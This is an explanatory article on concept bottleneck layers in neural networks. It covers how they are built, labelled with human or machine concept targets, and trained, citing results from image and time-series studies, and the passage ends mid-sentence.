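# Concept bottleneck layers in neural networks

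## What a concept bottleneck layer is

A concept bottleneck layer is a hidden layer of a neural network whose parts stand for properties that people named before training. A hidden layer is an intermediate step of calculation between a network's input and its output, and in an ordinary network nobody decides what the numbers in it mean. In a concept bottleneck layer, each part has a label, such as "striped chest" or "hour of day", and training penalizes the network when a part does not match its label. People build networks this way so that they can see what a prediction is based on and change it. The method requires labels and extra computation, and it can reduce accuracy.

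*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the idea its present name and its standard example, a model that grades knee x-rays. The grade expresses the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, and radiologists assign it by looking for findings such as bone spurs, calcification and a narrowed joint space. The dataset had 36,369 examples, with radiologists' scores for ten such findings alongside the grade. The model first estimates the ten scores from the pixels, then computes the grade from those estimates alone. If a radiologist notices that what the model scored as a bone spur is only an image artefact, she can overwrite that score, rerun the second step and see whether the grade falls.

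### Encoder, predictor and concept

A concept here is a property with a human-readable name, fixed before training, that some part of a layer is meant to represent. That part is called a component. In the x-ray model, a component is a single unit (one number), but components can be larger. The concept target is the label or signal that gives the concept's value for a particular input.

Write x for the input and suppose there are k concepts. The encoder g turns the input into k predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The predictor f turns those values into the output, ŷ = f(ĉ). A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a model of the form f(g(x)), in which the input can affect the output only by way of ĉ. (Notation varies. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, keep g for a first step from the input to general-purpose features and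 use a separate function for the step from features to concepts.)

For the x-rays, g was ResNet-18, an existing image network that Koh and colleagues trained further, and f was a small three-layer network. They also built a model to tell 200 bird species apart in 11,788 photographs. Its concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the attributes. Both times, they took a network that already did the task, resized one of its layers to k units, and added a penalty for each unit that missed its concept target. They compared training g and f jointly with training them separately. The targets are necessary only during training, after which the model predicts the concepts itself.

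The model's task accuracy is how well f(g(x)) predicts the output, and its concept accuracy is how well g(x) predicts the concepts. One can be high while the other is low, and a user of the x-ray model would want to know if it predicted the grade well but the findings poorly.

### What an ordinary hidden layer lacks

A narrow layer does not by itself make its units represent concepts. Koh and colleagues trained standard models with the same narrow layer but no concept penalty, and others without the narrow layer. The two had nearly the same task error on the x-rays (0.441 and 0.443, as root mean square error on a grade from 0 to 3). Restricting the calculation to ten numbers therefore barely changed the error, but it also didn't make any of those numbers represent "bone spurs".

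Training a network only on its task may leave the meaning of its units open. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, consider a network of two linear layers, f(x) = xW₁W₂. Rotating the values between the layers by a matrix O and undoing the rotation in the second layer gives xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, which is the same function. Each unit in the middle now holds a different mixture, but the outputs are unchanged, so a penalty on wrong outputs is the same for both versions. Applying a non-linear function to each unit separately breaks this symmetry, and Ferrando and colleagues expect single units to be meaningful more often in that case, but no one has chosen what those units mean.

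An ordinary layer may also contain the information in some scrambled form. To test this, Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to their standard models. A linear probe is a simple predictor, trained after the model, that predicts a concept from the model's activations (the numbers its layers produce for an input). On the x-rays, the best probe had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and its correlation with the true scores was 0.72, compared with 0.84. On the birds, the probes got about 9% of attributes wrong and the bottleneck models about 3%. The correlation of 0.72 suggests that the standard model had learned a good deal about bone spurs and joint spaces without being trained to predict them. But even when a probe predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept.

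An intervention overwrites a component's value and then runs the rest of the model. It acts on the model, not on the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which they suppose is highly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis. But this does not mean that treating the swelling would treat the arthritis.

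### Forerunners

The two-step scheme predates its name. Koh and colleagues trace it to 2009 work by Kumar and colleagues on recognising faces and by Lampert and colleagues on identifying animals, both of which predicted attributes first and then identities. Networks trained to predict outputs directly from raw inputs soon became more accurate, so using concepts seemed to require sacrificing performance. The scheme remained in use mainly where examples were scarce, since a system that can already recognise stripes and four legs can use them to help identify an animal for which it has few examples. From 2018, several groups revived it with deep networks for specific tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease and answering questions about images. Giving each concept its own neuron is an even older idea, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, compare it to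 the "localist" representations of early neural network research.

The 2020 paper added a recipe for converting any network into a concept bottleneck model, given concept labels, and a systematic study of interventions. Of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

### The parts of a transformer

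It is obvious what a component is in an image network with one unit per concept, but a transformer has several candidates. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. People now build language models on it and also use it to forecast time series.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one; in a time series, it can be one time step. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of 512 numbers in the original version), and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer relevant here has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

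The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, eight in the original Transformer. For each token, a head computes a weight for every position the token can attend to, and these weights add up to one. The head then takes a short vector (64 numbers) from each of those positions, multiplies it by the position's weight, and adds up the results. The block joins the eight heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, to get a full-length vector again.

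Joining the heads end to end makes them look inseparable, but they aren't. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut the output projection W into one block of columns per head. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the results of the heads, the output of the attention block is then

W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W₈r₈.

Each head therefore makes its own contribution to a sum, and one can replace r₂ without touching the other terms. This is what makes a head a plausible place to put a concept. (It doesn't show that a head in an ordinary transformer has a single meaning, only that there is a separate thing there to give a meaning to.)

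The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second reduces it back to 512. A designer can divide the block's output into slices and assign a concept to each slice.

A residual connection lets information bypass a bottleneck. Around each block, the model adds the block's input to its output, so it passes on x + block(x) rather than block(x), leaving aside a rescaling step. Elhage and colleagues describe the running sum as a communication channel that every block adds to, and where information stays unless a later block removes it. When Ferrando and colleagues multiply out a simplified two-layer model, one term is the input vector going directly to the output without passing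 through any block. So even if every head in a layer represented its concept perfectly and held nothing else, the next layer would still receive the unaltered x alongside the heads' outputs. To make information pass through the heads, a builder has to cut the residual connection at that point.

### Strict bottlenecks and softly constrained layers

In a strict bottleneck, the output depends only on the predicted concept values. This assumes, as Knab and colleagues point out, that the output is independent of the input given the concepts, so someone who knew the concepts would learn nothing more about the answer from the image. This is roughly true for the knee grade, because radiologists assign the grade directly from the findings. For most tasks, nobody has such a complete list of concepts. When concepts are missing, the model either loses information it needs and becomes less accurate, or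 encodes the extra information in the concept values, which is called leakage. For example, a real-valued score for "bone spurs" can also carry information about other features of the image.

van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2026), in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series*, chose a softer constraint on purpose. Their concept bottleneck transformer layer (CBTL) is one layer in a forecasting model, in which each head, or each slice of the feed-forward output, is a component. During training a penalty pushes a component to be "similar, but not identical" to its concept, as measured by centered kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. One concept is the hour of the day and another is the output of a simple linear forecasting model. They cut the residual connection around the bottleneck. In their main experiments they also left one component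 free, with no concept attached, to carry whatever else the forecast needs.

The word "bottleneck" covers two different guarantees. In the x-ray model, the predictor receives ten numbers, each with a name. In the CBTL, the next stage receives whole vectors that resemble their concepts to some measured degree and may hold other information, plus one unnamed vector. Everything must still pass through the CBTL, but that can include information that doesn't correspond to any named concept.

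Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe a related compromise called a hybrid bottleneck, where y = f(c, z) and z is a side channel of unlabelled information. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that if z also contains evidence of bone spurs, changing the bone-spur value in c no longer changes everything the model uses about bone spurs. The same objection applies to the free component in a CBTL. Van Sprang and colleagues answer that one can at least monitor what goes through it. That's an improvement on a residual connection, but monitoring doesn't keep the concept out of the free component.

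A multitask model predicts the concepts and the output side by side from the same features. It looks similar to a bottleneck model but isn't a bottleneck of either kind, because its output doesn't depend on the concept predictions and overwriting them doesn't change it. Koh and colleagues trained such models too, and on the bird task theirs had the lowest error (16.2%, against 17.5% for the standard model and 19.9% for the best bottleneck). Someone who wanted the concept labels only to improve accuracy would therefore have picked the multitask model, so the case for the bottleneck has to rest on what one can do with the concepts afterwards.

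### Searching a finished model instead

The alternative is to train a model in the usual way and look for concepts later. Lee and colleagues survey several methods. In network dissection, researchers measure how much the image region where a unit is active overlaps with the region that people have marked as, say, "head". For a concept activation vector, they fit a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on examples with stripes from its activations on examples without them. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "stripes". In probing, researchers also fit a classifier to activations, often to predict linguistic properties such as the tense of a sentence.

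These methods leave the model as it is, which helps anyone who can't retrain it. Their weakness is that a successful probe may have found only a correlation, because the probe is trained separately and the model may not use the same features. A probe also can't find a concept that the model never learned.

The builder of a concept layer chooses where the concepts go, whereas someone studying a finished model has to find the right neurons first. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2025), an earlier presentation of the CBTL, calls the first approach forward engineering, as opposed to reverse engineering. This difference is more useful than the one Gao and colleagues draw, which is whether the interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Their distinction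 is a little too simple, because the neurons in a finished model are on that path as well, and researchers also intervene on them. For example, Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which the experimenters suppressed or doubled neurons that seemed to hold a fact and measured how well the model then predicted it.

### Three claims to test

The first reason to build a concept bottleneck is to get explanations that people can read. The x-ray model's ten scores look like an explanation, such as "spurs present, joint space narrow, severe grade." They also help locate mistakes, since a wrong grade can come from a misread finding or from a bad inference based on correct findings. But this works only if each score measures the concept it is named for, and the explanation is complete only if the predictor f is simple enough to follow. The bird model's f computes weighted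 sums, which are simple enough, but the x-ray model's f is a three-layer network, so a user can read the findings without being able to follow how they are combined into a grade.

People also hope to correct a model's predicted concepts by hand, but how well this works depends on how closely those predictions match the true concepts. Koh and colleagues say they would not expect meaningful results from interventions on a model with low concept accuracy. They found an example in an x-ray model trained with too little weight on the concepts, where replacing the predicted findings with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

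The transformer version is also meant to give each concept a known location. In its appendix, *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* replaces the hour-of-day component and leaves the other two alone, which is possible because the layer's construction fixes where that concept is represented. The construction can't guarantee that the concept is represented nowhere else. The forecasting model also receives the timestamps of the future steps as a separate input, so the time of day might reach the forecast by another route. If it does, replacing the component should have only part of the effect that its label suggests, which an experiment can measure.

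## Choosing the concepts and obtaining their training targets

In practice, people tend to choose concepts for which they can get training targets. These targets come from human annotators, other neural networks, a mixture of the two, or a formula. The hour of day is easy to label in a time series because every reading has a timestamp, but most concepts take more work, such as bone spurs, which take a radiologist's time to label.

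### Labels from people

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) write in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that expert labels are expensive to collect and seldom available. For example, they use CUB, the dataset of bird photographs from the previous section. Their split has about 4,800 training photographs with 112 attributes each, so labelling them all takes more than half a million yes-or-no judgements.

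The raw bird labels also contain mistakes. Koh and colleagues corrected them by majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", they marked every crow as black-winged. This removes stray errors, but the target now describes the species rather than the photograph. Where males and females differ in colour, some birds get a wrong target, and a crow whose wings are out of frame still counts as black-winged. Labelling by species could also have taken much less work, since someone with a field guide could fill in a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, or 22,400 entries, without looking at the photographs. The x-ray scores, by contrast, describe individual images.

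### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model has learned from images paired with text and can compare the two. CLIP, the usual choice for building CBMs, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Its score for an image x and a text t is the cosine similarity of their vectors,

s(x, t) = cos(E_image(x), E_text(t)),

which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

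Label-free CBMs use CLIP's scores as the concept targets, so nobody labels concepts by hand. The builder gets the list of concepts by asking a large language model which features would help to identify each class. CLIP then scores how well every training image matches the words for every concept. Training pushes each component towards its concept's score, and a linear layer with mostly zero weights then learns to predict the class from the components.

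The resulting models are almost as accurate as the networks they start from. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2024) reports that a label-free CBM correctly classified 78.1% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects, compared with 80.9% for the original network. On CUB, the figures were 74.4% and 76.7%. But the ImageNet model used about 4,200 concepts for an average image, too many to read through.

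To check such labels, Debole and colleagues compared three vision-language models with human annotators. The models were CLIP, Grounding DINO, which draws a box round a named thing in an image, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. They used three datasets: CUB, CelebA (celebrity faces, with 39 attributes such as hair colour and glasses) and Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes, with 42 attributes such as an object's shape and colour). Precision falls when a model adds concepts that people did not mark, and recall falls when it misses concepts that they did mark.

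| Model (precision / recall) | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Grounding DINO's labels for the birds look good enough to train on. CLIP's labels are poor on all three datasets. The Shapes3d results are odd, because the models have presumably all seen many red and round objects. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images are too unlike the models' training data. The comparison treats the human labels as the truth, so a human mistake counts against the model. All three models are also small by 2026 standards. Debole and colleagues allow that a bigger model might do better, though it would need more computation.

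A builder would not notice bad labels by checking the finished model's accuracy. When Debole and colleagues restricted every model to the same 112 bird attributes, the label-free CBM predicted the species about as well as a CBM trained on human labels (an F1 score of 0.68 compared with 0.69, where 1 is perfect). But its concept scores were close to useless. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.45 for these scores, compared with 0.97 for the CBM with human labels. This measure is the chance that a photograph with an attribute gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. (The 2025 paper reports lower values for both models, 0.25 and 0.91, but the gap is still large.) The label-free model's components held enough information to tell the species apart, but they did not represent the attributes they were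 named after.

Part of the trouble is that CLIP responds more to the kind of object in an image than to the object's visible parts. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, using pairs of classes, each with a concept that belongs only to the first class, such as foxes and cars with the concept "tail". They compared CLIP's average score for the concept in three groups of images, which in this example would be foxes with a visible tail, foxes with the tail hidden, and cars.

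On CUB, the average was 15.58 when the part was visible, 15.61 when it wasn't, and 12.73 for the other class. So CLIP could tell the classes apart but not whether the part was in the picture. Kazmierczak and colleagues also counted how often the group without the concept got a higher average than the group with it. This happened in 50% of cases on CUB, as often as a coin toss would give, and in 40% on ImageNet and on a set of historic buildings. They call the problem concept hallucination. (These are comparisons between group averages, so 50% is not the error rate for single images.)

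A high score for "tail" on a picture of a fox whose tail is hidden is an error only if the concept means that a tail is visible. If it means that the animal has a tail, the score is correct, and the majority-vote labels for CUB use concepts in this second sense. But someone who reads "tail" in an explanation will assume that the tail was in the picture. To bring the scores closer to what is visible, Kazmierczak and colleagues break CLIP's score into contributions from each attention head and image patch, and try to keep only those that come from the object itself. They report that a CBM built this way loses little accuracy.

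### A few human labels, spread further

CLIP's image vectors can be useful even when its concept scores are not, because similar photographs tend to have similar vectors. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues have an expert label a small number of images, then predict the remaining labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby labelled examples. The similarity between two images is computed as exp(−d²/2ρ²), where d is the distance between their vectors and ρ is a length fitted to the data. The method also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and they use this to choose which concepts to ask the expert about next.

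The labelled set began with 40 images and grew by 60 in each of five rounds, to a total of 340. Labelling 340 birds for all 112 attributes would take 38,080 judgements, or 7% of the full number. With these labels, the F1 score for bird concepts was 0.82 using CLIP's vectors and 0.89 using those of DINOv3, a newer image model. The label-free CBM scored 0.48, and a CBM with labels from Grounding DINO scored 0.79. A CBM with all the human labels scored 0.86, but it didn't use DINOv3's vectors.

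Using fewer labels can worsen performance. On the celebrity faces, the new method reached 0.69 at best, compared with 0.77 for the CBM with all the labels. With DINOv3's vectors, a plain linear classifier fitted to few labels did as well as the Gaussian process on the faces and on a set of skin lesions, so much of the gain seems to come from having some human labels and good vectors. The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration. Its calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is correct, was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the fully labelled CBMs.

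Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use machine-generated concept labels without any human ones, and try to discard the doubtful labels. The language model GPT-3 lists features for each class, and Grounding DINO looks for them in the images and attaches a confidence to each box it draws. The method keeps the concepts whose confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Li and Huai hold back 20% of the training images and choose the strictest value at which three average losses stay under limits fixed in advance. One loss measures how well the kept concepts match the image compared with the concepts of other classes, another how well they cover the list for the right class, and the third how varied they are. A theorem guarantees that the average losses will also stay under the limits on new images if they come from the same source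 as the held-back ones.

In one example, the procedure removed "yellow eyes" from the labels of a bird that didn't have them. The final model was 75.5% accurate on CUB, compared with 74.4% for an earlier method that also takes its labels from Grounding DINO.

The guarantee only prevents the method from discarding too many concepts, because adding a concept to the set never increases any of the three losses. Grounding DINO's confidence alone determines which concepts are discarded. Because the losses are computed from similarities between image and text vectors, all three can be within their limits even when a kept concept is absent from the image.

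### Targets that a formula can supply

Time series have few ready-made concepts like "striped chest". Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, an early version of their work on the CBTL, therefore chose two targets that a computer can work out for a series from almost any field. One is the output of an autoregressive model, which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of past values:

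x̂(t+1) = w₁x(t) + w₂x(t−1) + … + wₚx(t−p+1).

They fit the weights to the transformer's training data. A linear model's prediction is an unusual concept, but it has a name and a definite value for every input, and a reader can trace it back to the weights. If w₂₄ is large in an hourly series, for example, the forecast relies heavily on the value at the same hour of the previous day. The prediction is also relevant to the task because it is itself a forecast, and it serves as a baseline for the transformer's performance.

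The other target is the hour of day. The transformer receives four time features for each step (hour of day, day of week, day of month and day of year), but van Sprang and colleagues use only the hour as a simplified notion of time. This makes sense for electricity use or traffic, which follow a daily rhythm.

These targets contain no annotator error, but they can be useless. In a series with one reading a day, the hour never changes, so the component trained to match it has nothing to learn. The autoregressive forecast can be easy to trace but explain little, because its weights may show that tomorrow's demand will probably resemble today's, but not why demand is high.

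Formulas in temporal logic are closer to what an engineer would call a concept. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, give the example of a room whose temperature "will reach 25 degrees within the next 10 minutes" and then stay above 22 degrees for the following hour. In signal temporal logic, this is

F[0,10] (T ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60] T ≥ 22),

where T is the temperature, F means "at some point in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval".

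Such a formula is true or false of a given series, but it also has a robustness, a number that measures by how much the series satisfies or violates it. The robustness of T ≥ 25 is T − 25. The robustness of "and" is the smaller of the two values, that of G is the smallest value in the interval, and that of F is the largest. Suppose the room reaches 26 degrees at minute 6 and never falls below 23.5 in the hour after that. The two parts then have values of 1 and 1.5, so the value for minute 6 is 1. If no other moment in the first ten minutes has a higher value, the robustness of the whole formula is also 1. If the room had cooled to 21 degrees during that hour, the value for minute 6 would have been −1.

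Ferfoglia and colleagues generate random formulas of limited length instead of asking experts for them, and calculate each formula's robustness on a fixed collection of series. They keep a formula if its values differ enough from those of the formulas already kept, and prefer the simpler of two that behave alike. A short earlier paper, *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025), used the robustness itself as the concept's value. The later version compares the input with many reference series and combines the formula's robustness on those. The earlier choice seems better for explanation, because the number then has an exact meaning for the input series.

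The weakness of random formulas is that they can be readable and still describe nothing a doctor or an engineer would care about. Ferfoglia and colleagues also stretch the formulas' time intervals to fit datasets of different lengths, so a formula about an hour may become one about a day.

### Whether the list is complete

A strict bottleneck assumes that the list of concepts is complete, meaning that the input adds no information about the label once the concepts' values are known. Suppose the list is "black wings", "hooked bill" and "white belly", and two species both have black wings, a straight bill and a white belly. The predictor receives (1, 0, 1) for both, so it must give the same answer. If the two species are equally common, it can be right about them only half the time. If there are ten equally common species and the other eight can all be distinguished, the best possible accuracy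 is 90%. A better image network or more photographs wouldn't raise this limit, but adding "yellow legs" to the list might.

This assumes that the components hold only yes or no. With graded scores, the encoder could leak the species by giving "black wings" a value of 0.93 for one and 0.97 for the other, so accuracy above the limit is a warning sign of leakage. When labels are the same for a whole species, as in CUB, it is easy to check before training whether two species have identical rows in the table.

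A longer concept list usually raises accuracy, but higher accuracy isn't good evidence that the list is complete. Debole and colleagues note that the original evaluations of label-free methods on CUB used generated lists of up to ten thousand concepts, and that the methods did worse with the 112 human-made attributes. They suspect that a long list lets more information through even if its concepts are meaningless.

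### Concept frustration

A missing concept can also distort the ones on the list. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving toward one pole means moving away from the other. But diving into the ocean can bring a traveller nearer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

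Parisini and colleagues call the missing concept frustrating, and define this through the signs of three relations. Let A and B be concepts on the list and U one that is missing. The three are frustrated if

sign(A, B) ≠ sign(A, U) × sign(B, U).

The two distances are negatively related to each other, and depth is negatively related to both. The product on the right is positive while the left side is negative, so this is a case of frustration.

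How much accuracy the omission costs depends on these relations. For a yes-or-no task, and assuming linear relations and normally distributed concepts, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that the listed concepts allow:

½ + (1/π) arctan √(R/N).

R is the useful signal in the listed concepts, including what they reveal about the missing ones, and N is the signal that cannot be recovered from them, plus noise. In a simple example, one listed concept with variance 1 and one missing concept both push the output towards "yes" with weight 1, and N is 1. Then R = (1 + r)², where r is the covariance between the two concepts. If they are unrelated, the best accuracy is 75%. If r is 0.5, it rises to 81%, because the listed concept partly stands in for the missing one. If r is −0.5, it falls to 65%, because when one concept points to "yes", the other tends to point to "no".

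In 600 synthetic datasets, CBMs were less accurate and had higher error on the listed concepts when the missing concepts opposed the listed ones (frustration) than when they reinforced them. An ordinary classifier did about equally well in both cases, so the task itself had not become harder.

Detecting frustration in a real model requires candidates for U, which by definition has no labels. Parisini and colleagues get them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set. They compare these directions with the CBM's directions for the listed concepts, giving more weight to differences that change an ordinary classifier's output when it is close to undecided. In a simulated version of the navigation example, the resulting score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, while an unweighted score did not reliably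 separate the two.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the listed concepts and sentiment intensity left out. The second was telling gulls from terns, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape listed and a solid wing pattern left out. In both tasks, the frustration between the two listed concepts fell when they added the third. This is weak evidence, because each p-value was 0.0488 and came from ten rounds of cross-validation that share most of their data. The researchers had also picked concepts they already knew to be frustrated. A builder would want to find a concept she hasn't thought of, and even if the score indicated that one was missing, she would still have to work out what the unnamed direction means.

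### Questions to settle before training

A concept may not be defined for every input. Wing colour has no obvious value for a bird whose wings are out of frame, so the builder has to choose between "has black wings" and "black wings are visible", or leave such photographs out of the concept loss. The formula about room temperature needs up to 70 minutes of data, so it has no value for a half-hour recording. Transformers work token by token, and some concepts don't have a value for each token. The hour of day has a value at every time step, but sentiment belongs to a whole headline, and the word "the" in it has none. The builder can give every token the headline's value or apply the concept loss only once per headline, but these are different targets.

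The builder should also ask whether the model can learn the concept from its input. Language models sometimes propose concepts that nobody could see in a photograph, and Debole and colleagues point out that such concepts can still affect a CBM's decisions. Schrodi and colleagues object more generally to methods that convert a finished network into a CBM, because these methods assume the network already encodes whatever concepts the builder has listed. Their method instead extracts concepts from the network's activations. It reached 79.0% on ImageNet with an average of 21 concepts per image. However, someone has to name the concepts afterwards, so the builder loses the advantage of choosing them in advance.

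A precaution that takes less work is to label a few hundred examples and check whether a simple classifier can predict the concept on new ones. This helps distinguish a bad concept from bad labels. On the skin-lesion data in *Concepts Worth Having*, the label-free CBM's concept scores reached only 0.56 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Debole and colleagues reached 0.88 with CLIP's vectors and 340 expert-labelled images, so the images did contain the information and the label-free CBM's labels were at fault.

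Finally, the builder has to check whether the concept overlaps with another. Near-duplicates are easy to remove, as Li and Huai did with "dark grey plumage". Concepts that differ in meaning but rise and fall together in the data are harder to separate. In a series with a strong daily rhythm, the autoregressive forecast follows the hour of day, so the forecast component will also hold information about the hour, and replacing the hour component won't remove it. A table of correlations between the targets will show most such pairs before training. If two targets are always the same, training cannot give their components different meanings, so the builder has to merge the concepts or find examples in which they differ.

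## Training the layer to match the concepts

The concept loss penalizes a component more the further it departs from its concept's target. If the component is a single number, the loss can compare it with the target directly. But an attention head produces a vector at each time step, while a concept such as the hour of day is a single number. A CBTL therefore uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between examples in the head's output match those in the concept. A component can score near 1 and still match its concept less closely than the score suggests.

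### One unit per concept

Koh and colleagues added up the errors of each unit. For the x-ray findings, the error was the squared difference from the radiologist's score, and for the bird attributes it was a standard loss for yes-or-no classification. They compared three ways of training the encoder g, which predicts the concepts, and the predictor f, which computes the output from them.

- Independent training fits g to the concept targets c and separately fits f to predict the output y from the true values c. The predictor receives the encoder's predictions only when the finished model is in use.
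- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to predict y from the encoder's predictions g(x).
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing a weighted sum of the task loss L_Y and the concept losses L_C over the training examples:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

The schedules differ in how the model can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder often misses faint bone spurs, a sequential predictor can learn to rely less on the bone-spur unit. An independent predictor trains only on the true scores, so it can't learn to do this. In joint training, the encoder can also adjust its concept values to improve the output.

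The weight λ limits this adjustment. Suppose a model has one concept and a predictor that simply passes the concept value on, so ŷ = ĉ. The correct output is y = c + u, where u is something visible in the input that the concept doesn't cover. With squared errors, the joint loss for one example is

(ĉ − c − u)² + λ(ĉ − c)²,

which is smallest at ĉ = c + u/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the unit contains half of u, and at λ = 0.01 it contains 99% of it, which is a simple case of leakage. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training without concepts, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential schedule.

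Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high on held-out data. That λ was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The values aren't directly comparable, because the formula sums ten concept losses for an x-ray and 112 for a bird, and the two datasets use different kinds of loss.

The table gives their results on test data. The x-ray errors are root mean square errors, and the bird errors are the share of wrong answers. The standard model has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

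| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray findings | Bird species | Bird attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck had no cost in accuracy. Sequential and joint training both beat the standard model by more than the variation between training runs. The independent model's small lead is within that variation. On the birds, every bottleneck model was less accurate than the standard one, but joint training closed about two thirds of the gap that sequential training left. It also had the lowest error on the attributes, so the gain did not come from getting more attributes wrong. (The error counts only whether each yes-or-no prediction is right, so it wouldn't detect extra information in the unit's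 exact value.)

Part of the joint model's advantage on the birds depends on giving the predictor logits rather than probabilities. Each attribute unit produces a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the attribute is present, which a sigmoid function can turn into a probability between 0 and 1. In the sequential and joint models, the predictor f takes the logits as input. When Koh and colleagues gave a joint model's predictor the probabilities instead, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder. Logits may also help because they preserve more detail. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are almost equal, but their logits are 6.9 and 11.5, which a linear predictor can easily distinguish.

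### When concept training improves accuracy

A bottleneck restricts the model, but its concept targets also give the model additional information during training. On the x-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as a standard model trained on all of it. There was no comparable reduction in the data needed for the bird task.

Koh and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the inputs are normally distributed and everything is linear. There are d inputs and k concepts, and the noise in the concepts and the output has variances σ_C² and σ_Y². They compare the excess error, meaning the error above the lowest possible, of an independently trained bottleneck and a standard regression. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two is at most

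((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the output, this limit is 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the output, the limit is about 0.5. The bottleneck therefore helps most when the list of concepts is short and the labels are clean. The formula assumes that the concepts are enough to predict the output, so it does not account for the error added by an incomplete list.

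Concept training can also reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared against the same kind of background in training, but they shuffled these pairings for the test. The standard model misidentified the species in 62.7% of test photographs. The bottleneck models still misidentified 48.2% with joint or independent training and 49.6% with sequential training. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a poor predictor of it. The bottleneck models' attribute error was about 7%, twice as high as on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have the same effect.

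The best training schedule depends on the purpose. Joint training gives the best accuracy on the bird data, but an independently trained predictor learns from true concept values, so it is better suited to settings where a person will correct most of the concept predictions.

### A vector for each concept

A single number per concept leaves little room for anything the labels omit. *Concept Embedding Models* (Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which each concept has a vector instead. For every concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and uses them to estimate a probability p that the concept is present. The component is the mixture

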